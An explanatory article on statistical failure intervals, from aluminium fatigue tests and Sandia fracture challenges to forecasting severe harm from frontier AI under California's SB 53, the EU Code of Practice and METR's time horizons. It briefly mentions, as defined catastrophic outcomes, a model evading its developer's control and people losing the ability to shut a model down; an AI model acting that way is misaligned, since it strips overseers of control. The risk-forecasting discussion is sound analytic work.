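# Probability intervals for failure as a way to forecast severe harms from frontier AI

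## What does a probabilistic statement about failure say?

A probability interval for failure is a range, usually counted in load cycles, hours or years, within which a thing will fail with a stated probability. Engineers use these intervals mostly for metal fatigue, the gradual cracking of a part under repeated loads, to help them decide when to retire a turbine disc or whether a heart valve will last fifteen years. Meeker, Escobar and colleagues (2022) write in *Modern Statistical Models and Methods for Estimating Fatigue-Life and Fatigue-Strength Distributions* that engineers and scientists have collected fatigue data since the 1800s and have studied fatigue more than any other way of failing. Governments and AI companies now face the similar question of how likely a frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, is to contribute to a disaster. A forecast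 in the same form would be useful to them, but whether anyone can make one depends on what that form requires.

### The parts of a failure statement

One example of a failure statement is that an unnotched sheet specimen of the aluminium alloy 75S-T6, loaded repeatedly at an equivalent stress of 50,000 pounds per square inch, has a 90% probability of breaking after between 14,000 and 770,000 cycles.

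*Bayesian inference and model comparison for metallic fatigue data* (Babuška, Sawlan and colleagues, 2015) fits the model behind these numbers to 85 laboratory tests. The model treats the base-10 logarithm of a specimen's life as normally distributed. Its mean is 7.38 − 2.01 log₁₀(S − 35.04), where S is the equivalent stress in thousands of pounds per square inch, and its standard deviation is 0.5274. At S = 50 the mean is about 5.02, so the median life is roughly 104,000 cycles. The two ends of the range are 1.645 standard deviations below and above that mean on the logarithmic scale.

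The statement has five parts. One is the definition of failure, which here is a break. Meeker and colleagues list other definitions that engineers use, including the start of a crack, a crack of critical size and irreversible deformation. Under the US FAA's *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (2009), an engine disc's life is over when it has a crack about 0.030 inches long, well before the disc could burst. The probability that a disc develops such a crack is therefore different from the probability that it bursts.

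Exposure, the number of chances to fail, is measured here in load cycles. For a disc it would be measured in flights, so a year in a warehouse would add nothing. The interval runs from 14,000 to 770,000 cycles, a factor of more than fifty. The probability is 90%, with one specimen in twenty breaking before the lower end and one in twenty outlasting the upper end. Aircraft maintainers care mainly about early failures, so their quantity of interest (the number the decision depends on) is the lower end alone.

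The statement also applies only under certain conditions: this alloy, no notch, and a load of constant amplitude. The data leave out specimens that buckled or broke outside the test section. People tend to drop such conditions when they repeat a number, and keeping them true takes a good deal of work in aviation. Under the FAA guidance, a manufacturer should make the part by a "fixed process" that nobody may alter without engineering approval. The manufacturer should also keep checking that real flights resemble the assumed ones, since an engine's usage can change when it gets a new owner.

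### Scatter and parameter uncertainty

Two kinds of uncertainty can widen a range like this one. The first is scatter, or aleatory uncertainty. Specimens cut from the same alloy and loaded in the same way still break at very different times, and no amount of testing removes this variation. The second is parameter uncertainty, a kind of epistemic uncertainty, which arises because the engineer has only estimates of the model's constants, such as the 7.38 and the 2.01 above. More data reduce it, but Babuška, Nobile and Tempone (2006) note in *Reliability of Computational Science* that in practice nobody eliminates epistemic uncertainty entirely.

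A small example with invented figures shows the two at work. An engineer breaks n specimens and takes the base-10 logarithm of each life. The logarithms average 5.0, a median life of 100,000 cycles, with a standard deviation s of 0.5. *Reliable Prediction Intervals for Local Linear Regression* (2016) gives the standard formula for where the next specimen should fall, if the logarithms are normally distributed:

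mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter of the next specimen, and the 1/n accounts for the engineer's uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when n is small, because a small sample also gives a poor estimate of s.

| Specimens broken | 90% confidence interval for the median life | 90% prediction interval for the next specimen |
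|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33,000 to 300,000 cycles | 6,800 to 1.5 million cycles |
| 100 | 83,000 to 121,000 cycles | 15,000 to 680,000 cycles |
| Unlimited | exactly 100,000 cycles | 15,000 to 660,000 cycles |

With more tests the middle column closes to a point. The right-hand column stops narrowing at the width that scatter alone produces.

One shortcut is to treat the estimates as if they were the true values. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, call this the plug-in method and note that it ignores the sampling error in the estimates. With five specimens, it gives a range of 15,000 to 660,000 cycles, but over many repetitions, "90%" ranges computed this way would contain the next specimen's result only about 79% of the time. This shortfall in coverage usually shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of specimens. The aluminium statement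 above also uses a plug-in range, but it is based on 85 tests, so the shortfall should be small.

### Three intervals that look alike

A prediction interval is a range for one future outcome, such as the life of the next specimen. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown number, such as the median life of all specimens, and a confidence bound is a one-sided limit on such a number. For the aluminium data, Babuška and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 32.45 to 36.28 thousand pounds per square inch for the fatigue limit parameter, the stress below which their model predicts no fatigue failure. This interval is a range for a constant in the model and does not predict how long any specimen will last.

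The percentage on a confidence interval describes the procedure used to compute it. If many laboratories each drew their own sample and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not, so the confidence level is not the probability that this particular interval is right, as *Predictive Interval Models for Non-parametric Regression* (2014) explains.

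A Bayesian credible interval gives the probability that an unknown number lies in a given range, which is how many people want to read an interval. To get one, the analyst must first choose a prior, a probability distribution for the number before seeing the data, and then update it with the data. Meeker and colleagues did this for a titanium alloy, to estimate what share of specimens would eventually break at the lowest stress in their data. When the test stopped, 28 of the 37 specimens at that stress had not broken. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.708 to 0.9997, so given the model, the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true share lies in that range. A different prior could move the ends of the interval, and could move them noticeably because so few specimens broke.

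Prediction intervals have a Bayesian version too. The analyst computes the forecast under every possible value of the parameters, then averages the forecasts, weighting each by the updated probability of its parameter values. The resulting interval includes both scatter and uncertainty about the parameters.

The percentage attached to a non-Bayesian interval is an average over data sets. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) gives the example of a method whose intervals cover every future outcome half the time and 90% of future outcomes the other half. This qualifies as a 95% method, as does one whose intervals cover 95% every time. A user with a single interval cannot tell which kind of method produced it. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) separates the coverage of a method, which is fixed, from the coverage of the interval computed from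 one data set, which varies from sample to sample.

### "1 in 1,000" and "95% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000"

If a manufacturer states that a disc has a 1 in 1,000 probability of cracking within its approved life, about ten discs in a fleet of 10,000 should crack in that time. If it states instead that it is 95% confident the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it is describing what its tests have ruled out. The true rate may be 1 in 1,100 or 1 in a billion. It may also be above 1 in 1,000, though a sound procedure makes that error in at most one use in twenty. A fairly risky part that is well understood can therefore have the same bound as a very safe part that has barely been tested.

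Aviation rules state failure probabilities both with and without a confidence level. The FAA guidance of 2009 sets the acceptable risk at "1 cracked part out of 1000" and attaches no confidence level to it, but Meeker and colleagues describe the FAA's requirement as a lower 95% confidence bound on the life by which one disc in 1,000 has failed, which is stricter. A draft revision of the British military engine standard, MAA's *Def Stan 00-970 Part 11 Annex A* (2013), requires 95% confidence that the chance of a part having used up more than two thirds of its life by its retirement date is no more than 1 in 750. US law on the strength of materials in large aeroplanes, in the eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires "99 percent probability with 95 percent confidence" wherever the loss of a single member would cause a component to lose its structural integrity.

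The 99% describes the metal, while the 95% describes how strong the evidence about it is. Meeker and colleagues, who teach the subject, find that engineers often confuse the two.

Mistaking an upper bound on the failure rate for the chance of failure can do serious harm when the event is rare and its consequences are large. Someone who is 95% sure, in the Bayesian sense, that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 still gives a 5% probability to higher rates. If the true rate in that 5% case were 1 in 10, the chance of failure on the next trial would be at least 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200, which is five times the bound. Most of that chance would come from the case the bound excludes.

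### Two meanings of "calibration"

Engineers calibrate a model by setting its parameters from experimental data. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction* gives a simple example, predicting how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. The model has two unknown parameters, the strength of gravity and a friction coefficient, and each starts with a wide range of possible values. The experimenters time twelve drops of basketballs, baseballs and bowling balls from a 60-metre tower and keep the pairs of values that fit the results. The calibrated model agrees with those drops, but the tests included no softballs and no drops from 100 metres. Whether to trust the softball prediction depends on how broadly one draws the model's "domain of applicability", the National Academies' term for the conditions over which a model's predictions are reliable.

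Forecasters use "well calibrated" in a different sense, to mean that events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Checking this means comparing forecasts with outcomes, which is easy for weather. For daily high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, the same chapter compares the official forecast with the crude rule that tomorrow will be like today. Nine times in ten, the official forecast was within 6°F of the actual high, and the crude rule was within 14°F. Somebody who published the crude rule with a 90% range of ±14°F would be as well calibrated as the National Weather Service with ±6°F, but less useful. A forecaster who knows rather little can therefore still be well calibrated by accurately stating how large their errors are likely to be.

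A model's parameters may fit every experiment even though its 90% ranges contain the outcome only half the time. This miscalibration shows up only after many forecasts have been checked against outcomes, and in Norman one can be checked every day.

### The same form for AI

For AI, failure means severe AI harm, which is harm that an AI system materially contributed to and that exceeds a stated threshold of deaths, damage or loss of control. The threshold is a choice, and some laws now set one.

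The failure rate, also called the hazard rate, is the chance of failure per small unit of exposure, given no failure so far. If F(t) is the probability of having failed by exposure t, and f(t) is the corresponding density, the failure rate is f(t) / (1 − F(t)). It differs from the 1 in 1,000 in the disc example, which is the total probability of failure over a whole life.

A stationary process is one whose probabilities do not change over time. Fatigue testing can be stationary even though each specimen wears out, because each new specimen from the same production has the same odds of failing as the last. An adaptive adversary is a person or system that changes its behaviour after learning how a defence or test works. A burglar who studies the alarm before choosing a window is an adaptive adversary, unlike an aluminium specimen in a fatigue test.

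A failure statement about severe AI harm is harder to support with evidence than one about fatigue. The fatigue laboratory had 85 near-identical specimens, broke 73 of them, and could have ordered more, but nobody can repeat an AI catastrophe under controlled conditions.

Engineers have a milder form of this problem. Babuška, Nobile and Tempone observe that calibration experiments always differ from the case the engineer wants to predict, because nobody can test that case. Measurements of it seldom become available later, and when they do, it is typically because of an accident. Engineers work up from cheap tests on small metal samples to a few expensive tests on whole structures, and at each level they reject models that disagree with the results. A forecaster of AI catastrophe would need an equivalent of the small samples, and a reason to think that the way they fail is closely related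 to the catastrophe.

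## How do engineers put an interval on the number of cycles to failure?

To estimate a range of cycles to failure, an engineer tests specimens at several stresses until they break, fits a curve relating stress to the number of cycles survived, and measures how far individual specimens fall from that curve. Babuška and colleagues calculated the range quoted above for aluminium, 14,000 to 770,000 cycles, this way. They also fitted five other models to the same test data, which helps show how much of an interval comes from the metal and how much from the analyst's choices.

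### The tests and the curve

The Battelle Memorial Institute, an American research organisation, ran the tests, and the results appeared in 1951. For each of the 85 specimens the laboratory recorded the highest stress in the load cycle, the ratio R of the lowest stress to the highest, the number of cycles, and whether the specimen broke.

A load that swings between tension and compression does more damage than one that swings between tension and zero, even if both peak at the same stress. The study therefore converts every load to an equivalent stress:

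S = S_max × (1 − R)^q

The analysts fit q along with the other constants, and its value is 0.56 in the model from the previous section. A load cycling between zero and 50 ksi (thousands of pounds per square inch) has R = 0, so its equivalent stress is 50 ksi. A load cycling between 34 ksi of tension and 34 ksi of compression has R = −1, and its equivalent stress is also about 50 ksi.

The model's standard deviation is 0.5274 on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 in cycles. The typical life falls as the stress rises, and it grows without limit as the stress drops towards 35.04 ksi, the model's fatigue limit parameter.

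### Specimens that did not break

Twelve of the 85 specimens, which engineers call run-outs, had not broken when the laboratory stopped the machine. Recording a run-out's final count as a failure understates the specimen's life, and discarding the run-outs removes the toughest specimens from the sample. Without them, a simple curve fit to the aluminium data has a standard deviation of only 0.37, and its 90% range at 50 ksi is about 23,000 to 368,000 cycles. Discarding the run-outs raises the lower end of that range by more than half.

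Babuška and colleagues use the likelihood instead. This is the probability of the observed results, treated as a function of the model's constants, and the best-fitting constants are those that make it largest. A specimen that broke after nᵢ cycles contributes the probability density f of breaking at that count. A run-out contributes the probability of lasting longer than the count at which its test stopped:

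L(θ) = ∏ f(nᵢ | θ) over broken specimens × ∏ [1 − F(nᵢ | θ)] over run-outs

Here θ stands for all the constants together, and F is the probability of having broken by a given count.

If a specimen at 40 ksi is intact after 10 million cycles, the run-out contributes to the likelihood the probability of surviving that long. The fitted model puts the median life at that stress at about 960,000 cycles, and 10 million is 1.93 standard deviations above it on the logarithmic scale, so the probability is only 2.7%. Such a run-out pulls the fit towards a higher fatigue limit or more scatter. In the real data, the fatigue limit parameter is 25.4 ksi if the analyst counts the run-outs as breaks, 31.5 if the analyst drops them, and 35.0 if the likelihood treats them as survivals. Four of the twelve run-outs don't affect the last figure, because their stresses were below 35.0 and the model already treats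 survival there as certain. The same survival term lets a tester learn from trials in which nothing fails, which a later section covers.

### Uncertainty about the constants

The range of 14,000 to 770,000 cycles is a plug-in range, so it leaves out parameter uncertainty. The bootstrap can show this uncertainty by imitating the effect of drawing a different sample. The analyst draws 85 records at random from the original 85, allowing repeats, then refits the model, and does this many times. Babuška and colleagues did it 200 times, drawing separately within each group of tests that shared a value of R.

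The middle 95% of the refitted standard deviations ran from 0.355 to 0.646. If the median life at 50 ksi stays at 104,000 cycles, the lower end of the 90% range drops from 27,000 cycles to 9,000 as the standard deviation rises from 0.355 to 0.646.

The study also finds that the 5% point of the life distribution is less stable under the bootstrap than the median, which is a problem because the early failures are the ones a maintainer cares about. The 5% point depends on the estimated scatter as well as the estimated middle, so errors in both affect it. For a plain normal sample, its standard error is about one and a half times that of the median. For the 1-in-1,000 point that engine regulators use, the multiple is about 2.4, and the estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution at lives shorter than almost any that a sample of 85 would contain.

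The Bayesian prediction interval described earlier comes from the posterior predictive distribution:

p(n | data) = ∫ p(n | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

In the integral, p(n | θ) is the distribution of a new specimen's life for one set of constants θ, and p(θ | data) is the probability of that set given the tests. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average. Babuška and colleagues ran a random walk of 1,010,000 steps through the possible constants that visits each region in proportion to its probability. They discarded the first 10,000 steps and kept every fiftieth after that, leaving 20,000 sets of constants to average over.

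The study uses this average to score its models and does not give a range for 50 ksi, but its published means, spreads and correlations imply an approximate range of 13,000 to 880,000 cycles. So with 85 tests, parameter uncertainty widens the interval only a little. The priors are somewhat suspect because the analysts used the data twice, centring one set of priors on values already fitted to the same data. A flatter set raised the uncertainty in the fatigue limit parameter from 0.88 to 1.18 ksi, which is too small an increase to change that conclusion.

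### The choice of model

The study's data suggest that scatter varies with stress, although everything so far assumes that it is constant. Two of the study's other models relax this assumption. In one, the standard deviation depends on stress and is 0.83 at 40 ksi, 0.44 at 50 ksi and 0.11 at 80 ksi. The other gives each specimen its own fatigue limit, drawn from a distribution centred near 40 ksi, and replaces the normal distribution with a Weibull-type one that has a longer tail of early failures. The table applies each model's fitted constants to loads that cycle between zero and the stated peak.

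| Peak stress | 90% range, constant scatter | 90% range, scatter depends on stress | 90% range, each specimen has its own fatigue limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ksi | 130,000 to 7.1 million | 28,000 to 15 million | 105,000 upwards, with no upper end |
| 50 ksi | 14,000 to 770,000 | 16,000 to 446,000 | 33,000 to 220,000 |
| 80 ksi | 1,500 to 84,000 | 9,100 to 21,000 | 7,200 to 18,000 |

The interval at 40 ksi has no upper end because, in the last model, roughly a third of the specimens have fatigue limits above that stress and so never break. Real aluminium has no fatigue limit and always breaks eventually. Babuška and colleagues interpret "never" as "not within 20 million cycles", since the laboratory ran no tests much longer than that.

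The study ranks the models with several scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra constants. It also uses cross-validation, fitting each model to four-fifths of the data and scoring it on the remaining fifth. The model with individual fatigue limits comes first on nearly every score, and the constant-scatter model comes last. In cross-validation, the top-ranked model gave each held-out test result about 1.6 times the probability density that the constant-scatter model did, on geometric average.

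The range quoted in the previous section therefore comes from the worst of the study's models. Switching to the best one raises the lower end at 50 ksi from 14,000 to 33,000 cycles, a much bigger change than adding parameter uncertainty makes. The worst model does not always err on the safe side, since at 40 ksi it has the highest lower end of the three. All nine ranges in the table are labelled "90%", but that figure is correct only if the model used is correct. Barna Szabó, who co-wrote the study, writes in a later essay that the ranking of models depends on the data available, that new data can overturn it, and that analysts should treat models with close scores as equivalent.

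### The domain of calibration

Szabó uses the term "domain of calibration" for something close to the National Academies' domain of applicability. In his notation, a model turns input data D into quantities of interest F, using an idealisation I and measured parameters p. The domain of calibration is the set of allowed pairs (D, p), and Szabó counts it as part of the model. Its limits come from the experiments, which cover only some stresses and durations, and from the model's assumptions, such as small deformations. For the aluminium model, the domain is unnotched sheet of one alloy, under steady load cycles within the tested stresses, for lives up to about 20 million cycles. No test supports the formula's output for a notched part or for a billion cycles.

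An engineer can also make a model agree with measurements by what Szabó calls tuning, which leaves the model with hardly any domain. The engineer adjusts the stiffness of pieces of a computer model until the whole structure bends as the real one did, and errors in one piece can cancel errors in another. Calibration instead infers a physical property, such as stiffness or the rate at which a crack grows, by solving a well-defined mathematical problem, and that property should carry over to other parts made of the same material. A tuned model may be fine for calculating how forces spread through an airframe, but Szabó warns against using it for the stresses that determine where a crack will start.

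He illustrates this with a story from the early days of colour television. An engineer at the studio paints a banana purple, and his colleague at the receiver spends hours adjusting the colours until the banana looks yellow and everything else is the wrong colour.

Szabó also criticises the simulation standards published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and NASA. They cover whether the analyst carried out the right checks, and under NASA's the analyst grades the work from 0 to 4, but a reader cannot tell from a good grade how large the error in a prediction may be. By his own criteria, most model development projects, past and present, are improper. His company, Engineering Software Research and Development, sells simulation software and hosts these essays on its website, so his harsh verdicts on older programs call for some caution, but his distinction between following a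 procedure and knowing the size of an error is still valid.

Szabó goes further and says that engineers can rely on a properly developed model inside its domain. Tests cannot support so strong a claim, as a problem about a small hinged frame shows.

### The validation pyramid

In *Reliability of Computational Science*, Babuška and colleagues work through a problem that Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, set for a workshop in 2006. Four bars joined by hinges carry a fixed load, and the task is to find the probability that the midpoint of one bar moves by more than 3 mm. The reasoning is the same as for fatigue, although the load doesn't cycle. The one important unknown is the stiffness of the material, which varies from bar to bar and along each bar.

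Nobody can test the frame itself, so the evidence comes from tests of simpler objects. Engineers arrange these tests in a validation pyramid, with many cheap tests at the base and a few expensive ones at the top. In the frame problem, the base is 20 cm samples, the middle is 80 cm bars, and the top is a simpler frame.

The analysts fit the stiffness model to the small samples alone, then test it at the higher levels. At each level, they update a copy of the model with the new measurements and use both the original and the copy to predict the distribution of movement in the final frame. If the two distributions differ by 10% of the 3 mm limit or more, they reject the original. They compare predictions for the final frame because the size of an error in a test bar may not reflect its effect on the decision.

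One candidate model, which assumed that stiffness is constant along each bar, failed the test on the 80 cm bars however many samples the analysts used to fit it. Another assumed that stiffness varies independently from point to point. It passed the bar tests with every data set and the frame test with 5 or 20 small samples, so an engineer who stopped at 20 would have kept it. With 30 small samples and a second test frame, it reached the 10% limit and failed.

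A test can therefore reject a model but cannot prove it. A pass rules out only the models whose predictions for that test were off by more than the tolerance, and many models that disagree about the untested frame may remain. Babuška and colleagues connect the procedure to the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who held that we gain confidence in a theory when attempts to refute it fail. Whether a result counts as a pass also depends on the tolerance. In February 2006 the wing of an Airbus A380 broke in a test at 147% of the highest expected load, when the rules required 150%. An Airbus executive cited the 3% gap as evidence that the computer analysis was accurate, but the regulator considered the wing to have failed.

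### How far the data support a small probability

The final calculation has two layers, like the Bayesian forecast for aluminium. The analysts draw a plausible set of stiffness constants by bootstrapping, simulate many frames with those constants, then repeat with a new set. The failure probability is the share of frames that move more than 3 mm. They also compute an upper bound on this probability by lowering the 3 mm limit by the largest disagreement in the bar and frame tests. The ranges in the table cover three assumed shapes for the distribution of stiffness.

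| | Small data set | Medium data set | Large data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm samples | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 80 cm bars | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Test frames | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Computed failure probability | 1.4% to 2.1% | about 1 in 20,000 | 6 to 9 in 100 million |
| Upper bound | 18% to 19% | 1.7% to 2.1% | 0.14% to 0.30% |

Increasing the number of samples from 5 to 30 cuts the computed probability by a factor of at least 240,000, even though the frame and its load stay the same. The estimated scatter in stiffness happened to be nearly twice as large with 5 samples as with 30, and a probability far out in a tail is extremely sensitive to scatter. The upper bound falls by a factor of only about 60 to 140, and with 30 samples it is at least 24,000 times the computed probability.

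The upper bound is the figure to use for a decision, because thirty small samples cannot show that something happens less than once in ten million trials. An estimate that low comes mostly from extending an assumed curve far beyond the data. The comparison between models does not check it either, because Babuška and colleagues excluded the outermost 0.25% of each tail on the ground that tails are unstable. Even the upper bound is not guaranteed, since it assumes that the disagreements seen in the tests are about as large as the error in the final prediction. Nobody knows the true failure probability in this problem, and the study recommends trying such methods on artificial problems where the answer is known. Any forecast of a rare disaster also estimates a tail, usually from fewer tests.

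### Blind trials

Sandia has also run a series of contests, the Fracture Challenges, in which teams receive test data on a metal and drawings of an unfamiliar part, and predict how the part will break before they see the result. The contests test the same steps of calibration, modelling and uncertainty estimation, but they do not measure skill at predicting fatigue lives, because the parts tear under a single pull or blow.

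The first challenge, in 2012, showed how easily a stated condition can turn out not to hold. The steel specimens cracked along two different paths, which *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, by Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, attributes to small variations in where the workshop had drilled the holes. Specimens that closely matched the drawing tended to crack along one path, and those outside the permitted tolerance tended to crack along the other.

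For the second challenge, Boyce and colleagues (2016) list the predictions of 14 teams for a notched titanium sheet. Ten teams gave both a lower and an upper bound for the peak force. One of these ten ranges contained the average measured force when the testers pulled the sheet slowly, and five did when they pulled it fast. One team had added up its forces wrongly and was out by a factor of ten. Nearly all the other misses were too high, so an engineer who relied on them would have thought the part stronger than it was. The organisers had not told the teams what probability their bounds should represent, so we cannot tell from these counts whether, for example, a team's 90% ranges would contain the measured force 90% of the time.

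*The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) was stricter. It asked teams for the 20th and 80th percentiles of the force in a 3D-printed steel bar at four stages of stretching, and compared their answers with tests on 19 bars. Ten teams gave both percentiles at all four stages, and 10 of their 40 ranges contain the central measured value. A range meant to hold the middle 60% of bars should contain that value almost every time, so 25% is a poor result, even allowing for the tendency of a team's four ranges to miss together.

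The ranges missed because they were in the wrong place, even though most were wider than the real spread between bars. Kramer and colleagues found that elaborate methods for estimating uncertainty did no better than simple ones, probably because errors in the central prediction mattered more. This fits the aluminium study, where the choice of model moved the interval more than uncertainty about the constants did.

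All 21 teams predicted where the bar would crack, and at the smallest stretch 19 of them came within 10% of the measured force. The predictions were less accurate once the metal had begun to tear. At the largest stretch, the measured force was about 6.5 kilonewtons, and the predictions ranged from 0 to 9. Only two teams had a central curve that stayed within the measured bounds throughout.

The fourth challenge tested the models outside the conditions they were calibrated for. In *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Kramer, Ivanoff and colleagues, 2023), five Sandia teams predicted how fast a falling punch must travel to pierce an aluminium structure. The calibration tests had mostly stretched the metal, but the punch made it fail by shearing. Some teams added shear data from the literature, but the best blind predictions of the speed were still wrong by about 20% to 30%. One team cut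 its error to 3% after the organisers had compared the first predictions with the experiments.

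## What would such a statement look like for a frontier AI system, and does anyone make one?

A failure statement about a frontier AI system needs the same five parts as one about an aluminium sheet. California has defined a failure fairly precisely, and the EU has listed the kinds of disaster it is concerned about, but neither requires a developer to give a numerical probability. The closest thing to a complete statement is the time horizon that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, publishes for leading AI models, but it concerns whether an AI will finish a piece of work rather than whether it will hurt anyone.

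### What counts as the failure

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold. In the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion of property damage. Either must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

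- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These details affect what a forecaster counts as a failure. Fifty-one serious injuries count if they happen in one incident, but a thousand deaths in separate accidents do not. A cyberattack falls outside the second item if a hacker closely supervises the model throughout, however much damage the attack does. The law also leaves out information that the public can already get in a similar form from other sources, so a forecaster has to ask what the attacker could have learned without the model. Two investigators might therefore agree on the number of deaths and still disagree about whether the failure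 had occurred, a problem that doesn't arise when an aluminium specimen breaks.

The EU's list is broader and has no threshold. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four systemic risks that companies must assess if they sign: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Code is a voluntary way to meet the EU AI Act's duties for the most advanced models. The same four risks head the summary of a template that METR wrote for companies following the Code. A forecaster using this list would still have to decide how much manipulation, for example, counts as one failure.

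Companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Many incidents that are catastrophic under California's definition would fall well short of that, so the probability of reaching OpenAI's threshold will tend to be lower than the probability of reaching California's. A forecast is therefore incomplete unless it states its threshold.

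### Units of exposure

Neither the Californian definition nor the EU's list fixes a unit of exposure, and the choice changes how a risk sounds. Suppose each query to a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some harm, and the model receives a million queries a day. The expected number of harms is then one a day. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one harm in a day is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

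If each query has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure and a system handles a million queries a day, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a day and 99.9% over a week. The expected number of failures over the week is seven. The per-query and daily figures describe the same risk, but a company would presumably prefer to publish the per-query figure because it sounds smaller.

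The conversion assumes that the queries are independent, that the million is an accurate count, and that one in a million is the right average for the queries that arrive in use, which may be more likely to cause harm than those in a test set. The 63% depends on independence, though the expected number doesn't. If all the harms occur on one day in a hundred, when a new trick for getting round the safeguards is circulating, there can be about a hundred harms on that day and still an average of one a day, but the chance of any harm on a given day is only about 1%.

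The same arithmetic gives the per-query probability of catastrophe needed to keep the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year at 1%. For a model that receives a million independent queries a day, it is about 1 in 36 billion. At a billion queries a day, it is about 1 in 36 trillion.

Queries are easy to count but are a poor unit for measuring the risk of severe harm. Someone who used a model to help build a weapon would probably send hundreds of messages over weeks, and no single message would be the failure. A task, meaning a whole piece of work with a goal, is a better unit when the worry is what an AI agent does while it works unsupervised. But tasks differ in length and in how much access the agent has, so a two-minute file search would count the same as a week of work on a company's servers.

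Hours of attack are a suitable unit for measuring how long a skilled attacker needs to break a safeguard. To turn such a figure into a yearly probability, a forecaster also has to estimate how many people will attack, how skilled they are and how long they will keep trying.

A system-year, one AI system in use for one year, is closest to what a regulator needs, since the decision is usually whether to allow a model for some period. But it is unclear what counts as one system. A company may run many thousands of copies of a model at once. Counting each copy separately would greatly overstate the operating experience, since all the copies have the same weights (the numbers that training sets), and an input that makes one misbehave is likely to work on the rest. An engine maker can count discs separately because each disc has its own flaws. One advantage of system-years is that they cover a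 model that only its developer uses, which may receive no queries from the public. SB 53 also covers such internal use.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task at which an AI agent should succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take an expert two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

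METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it and taking the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until this autumn. For 29% of them, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

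The AI then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its passes and failures. In the notation of METR (2026), a research note on the method's assumptions, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length t. The curve simplifies to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability is one half. Setting the probability to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap like the one in the aluminium study. It redraws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve each time.

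The result for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, was a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The table shows this result alongside the aluminium statement and the harm that SB 53 describes.

| Part | Aluminium sheet | Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Catastrophic risk under SB 53 |
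|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The specimen breaks | The agent fails a task that a program scores | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Exposure | Load cycles | Task length in human working time | Not stated |
| Interval | 14,000 to 770,000 cycles | 5.3 to 66 hours | Not required |
| Probability | 90% that the next specimen's life falls in the range | 50% success at the horizon, with 95% confidence in the interval | "Foreseeable and material" |
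| Conditions | One alloy, no notch, steady load | Self-contained tasks in METR's suite, with set tools and limits | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |

Unlike the aluminium range, METR's range is a confidence interval for a constant in a curve, the task length at which the agent fails half the time. With unlimited tasks, the interval would shrink to a single length, but the agent would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

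### How firm the horizon is

METR finds that task selection affects a time horizon most, often by a factor of two in either direction. Using other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the task lengths may inflate the best models' horizons by roughly another 30%, although METR cannot rule out that these errors have no effect.

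Better results on short tasks can also lower the estimate for long ones. When METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

Data are sparse for long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, and METR warns on its own page that measurements above that length are unreliable with this suite.

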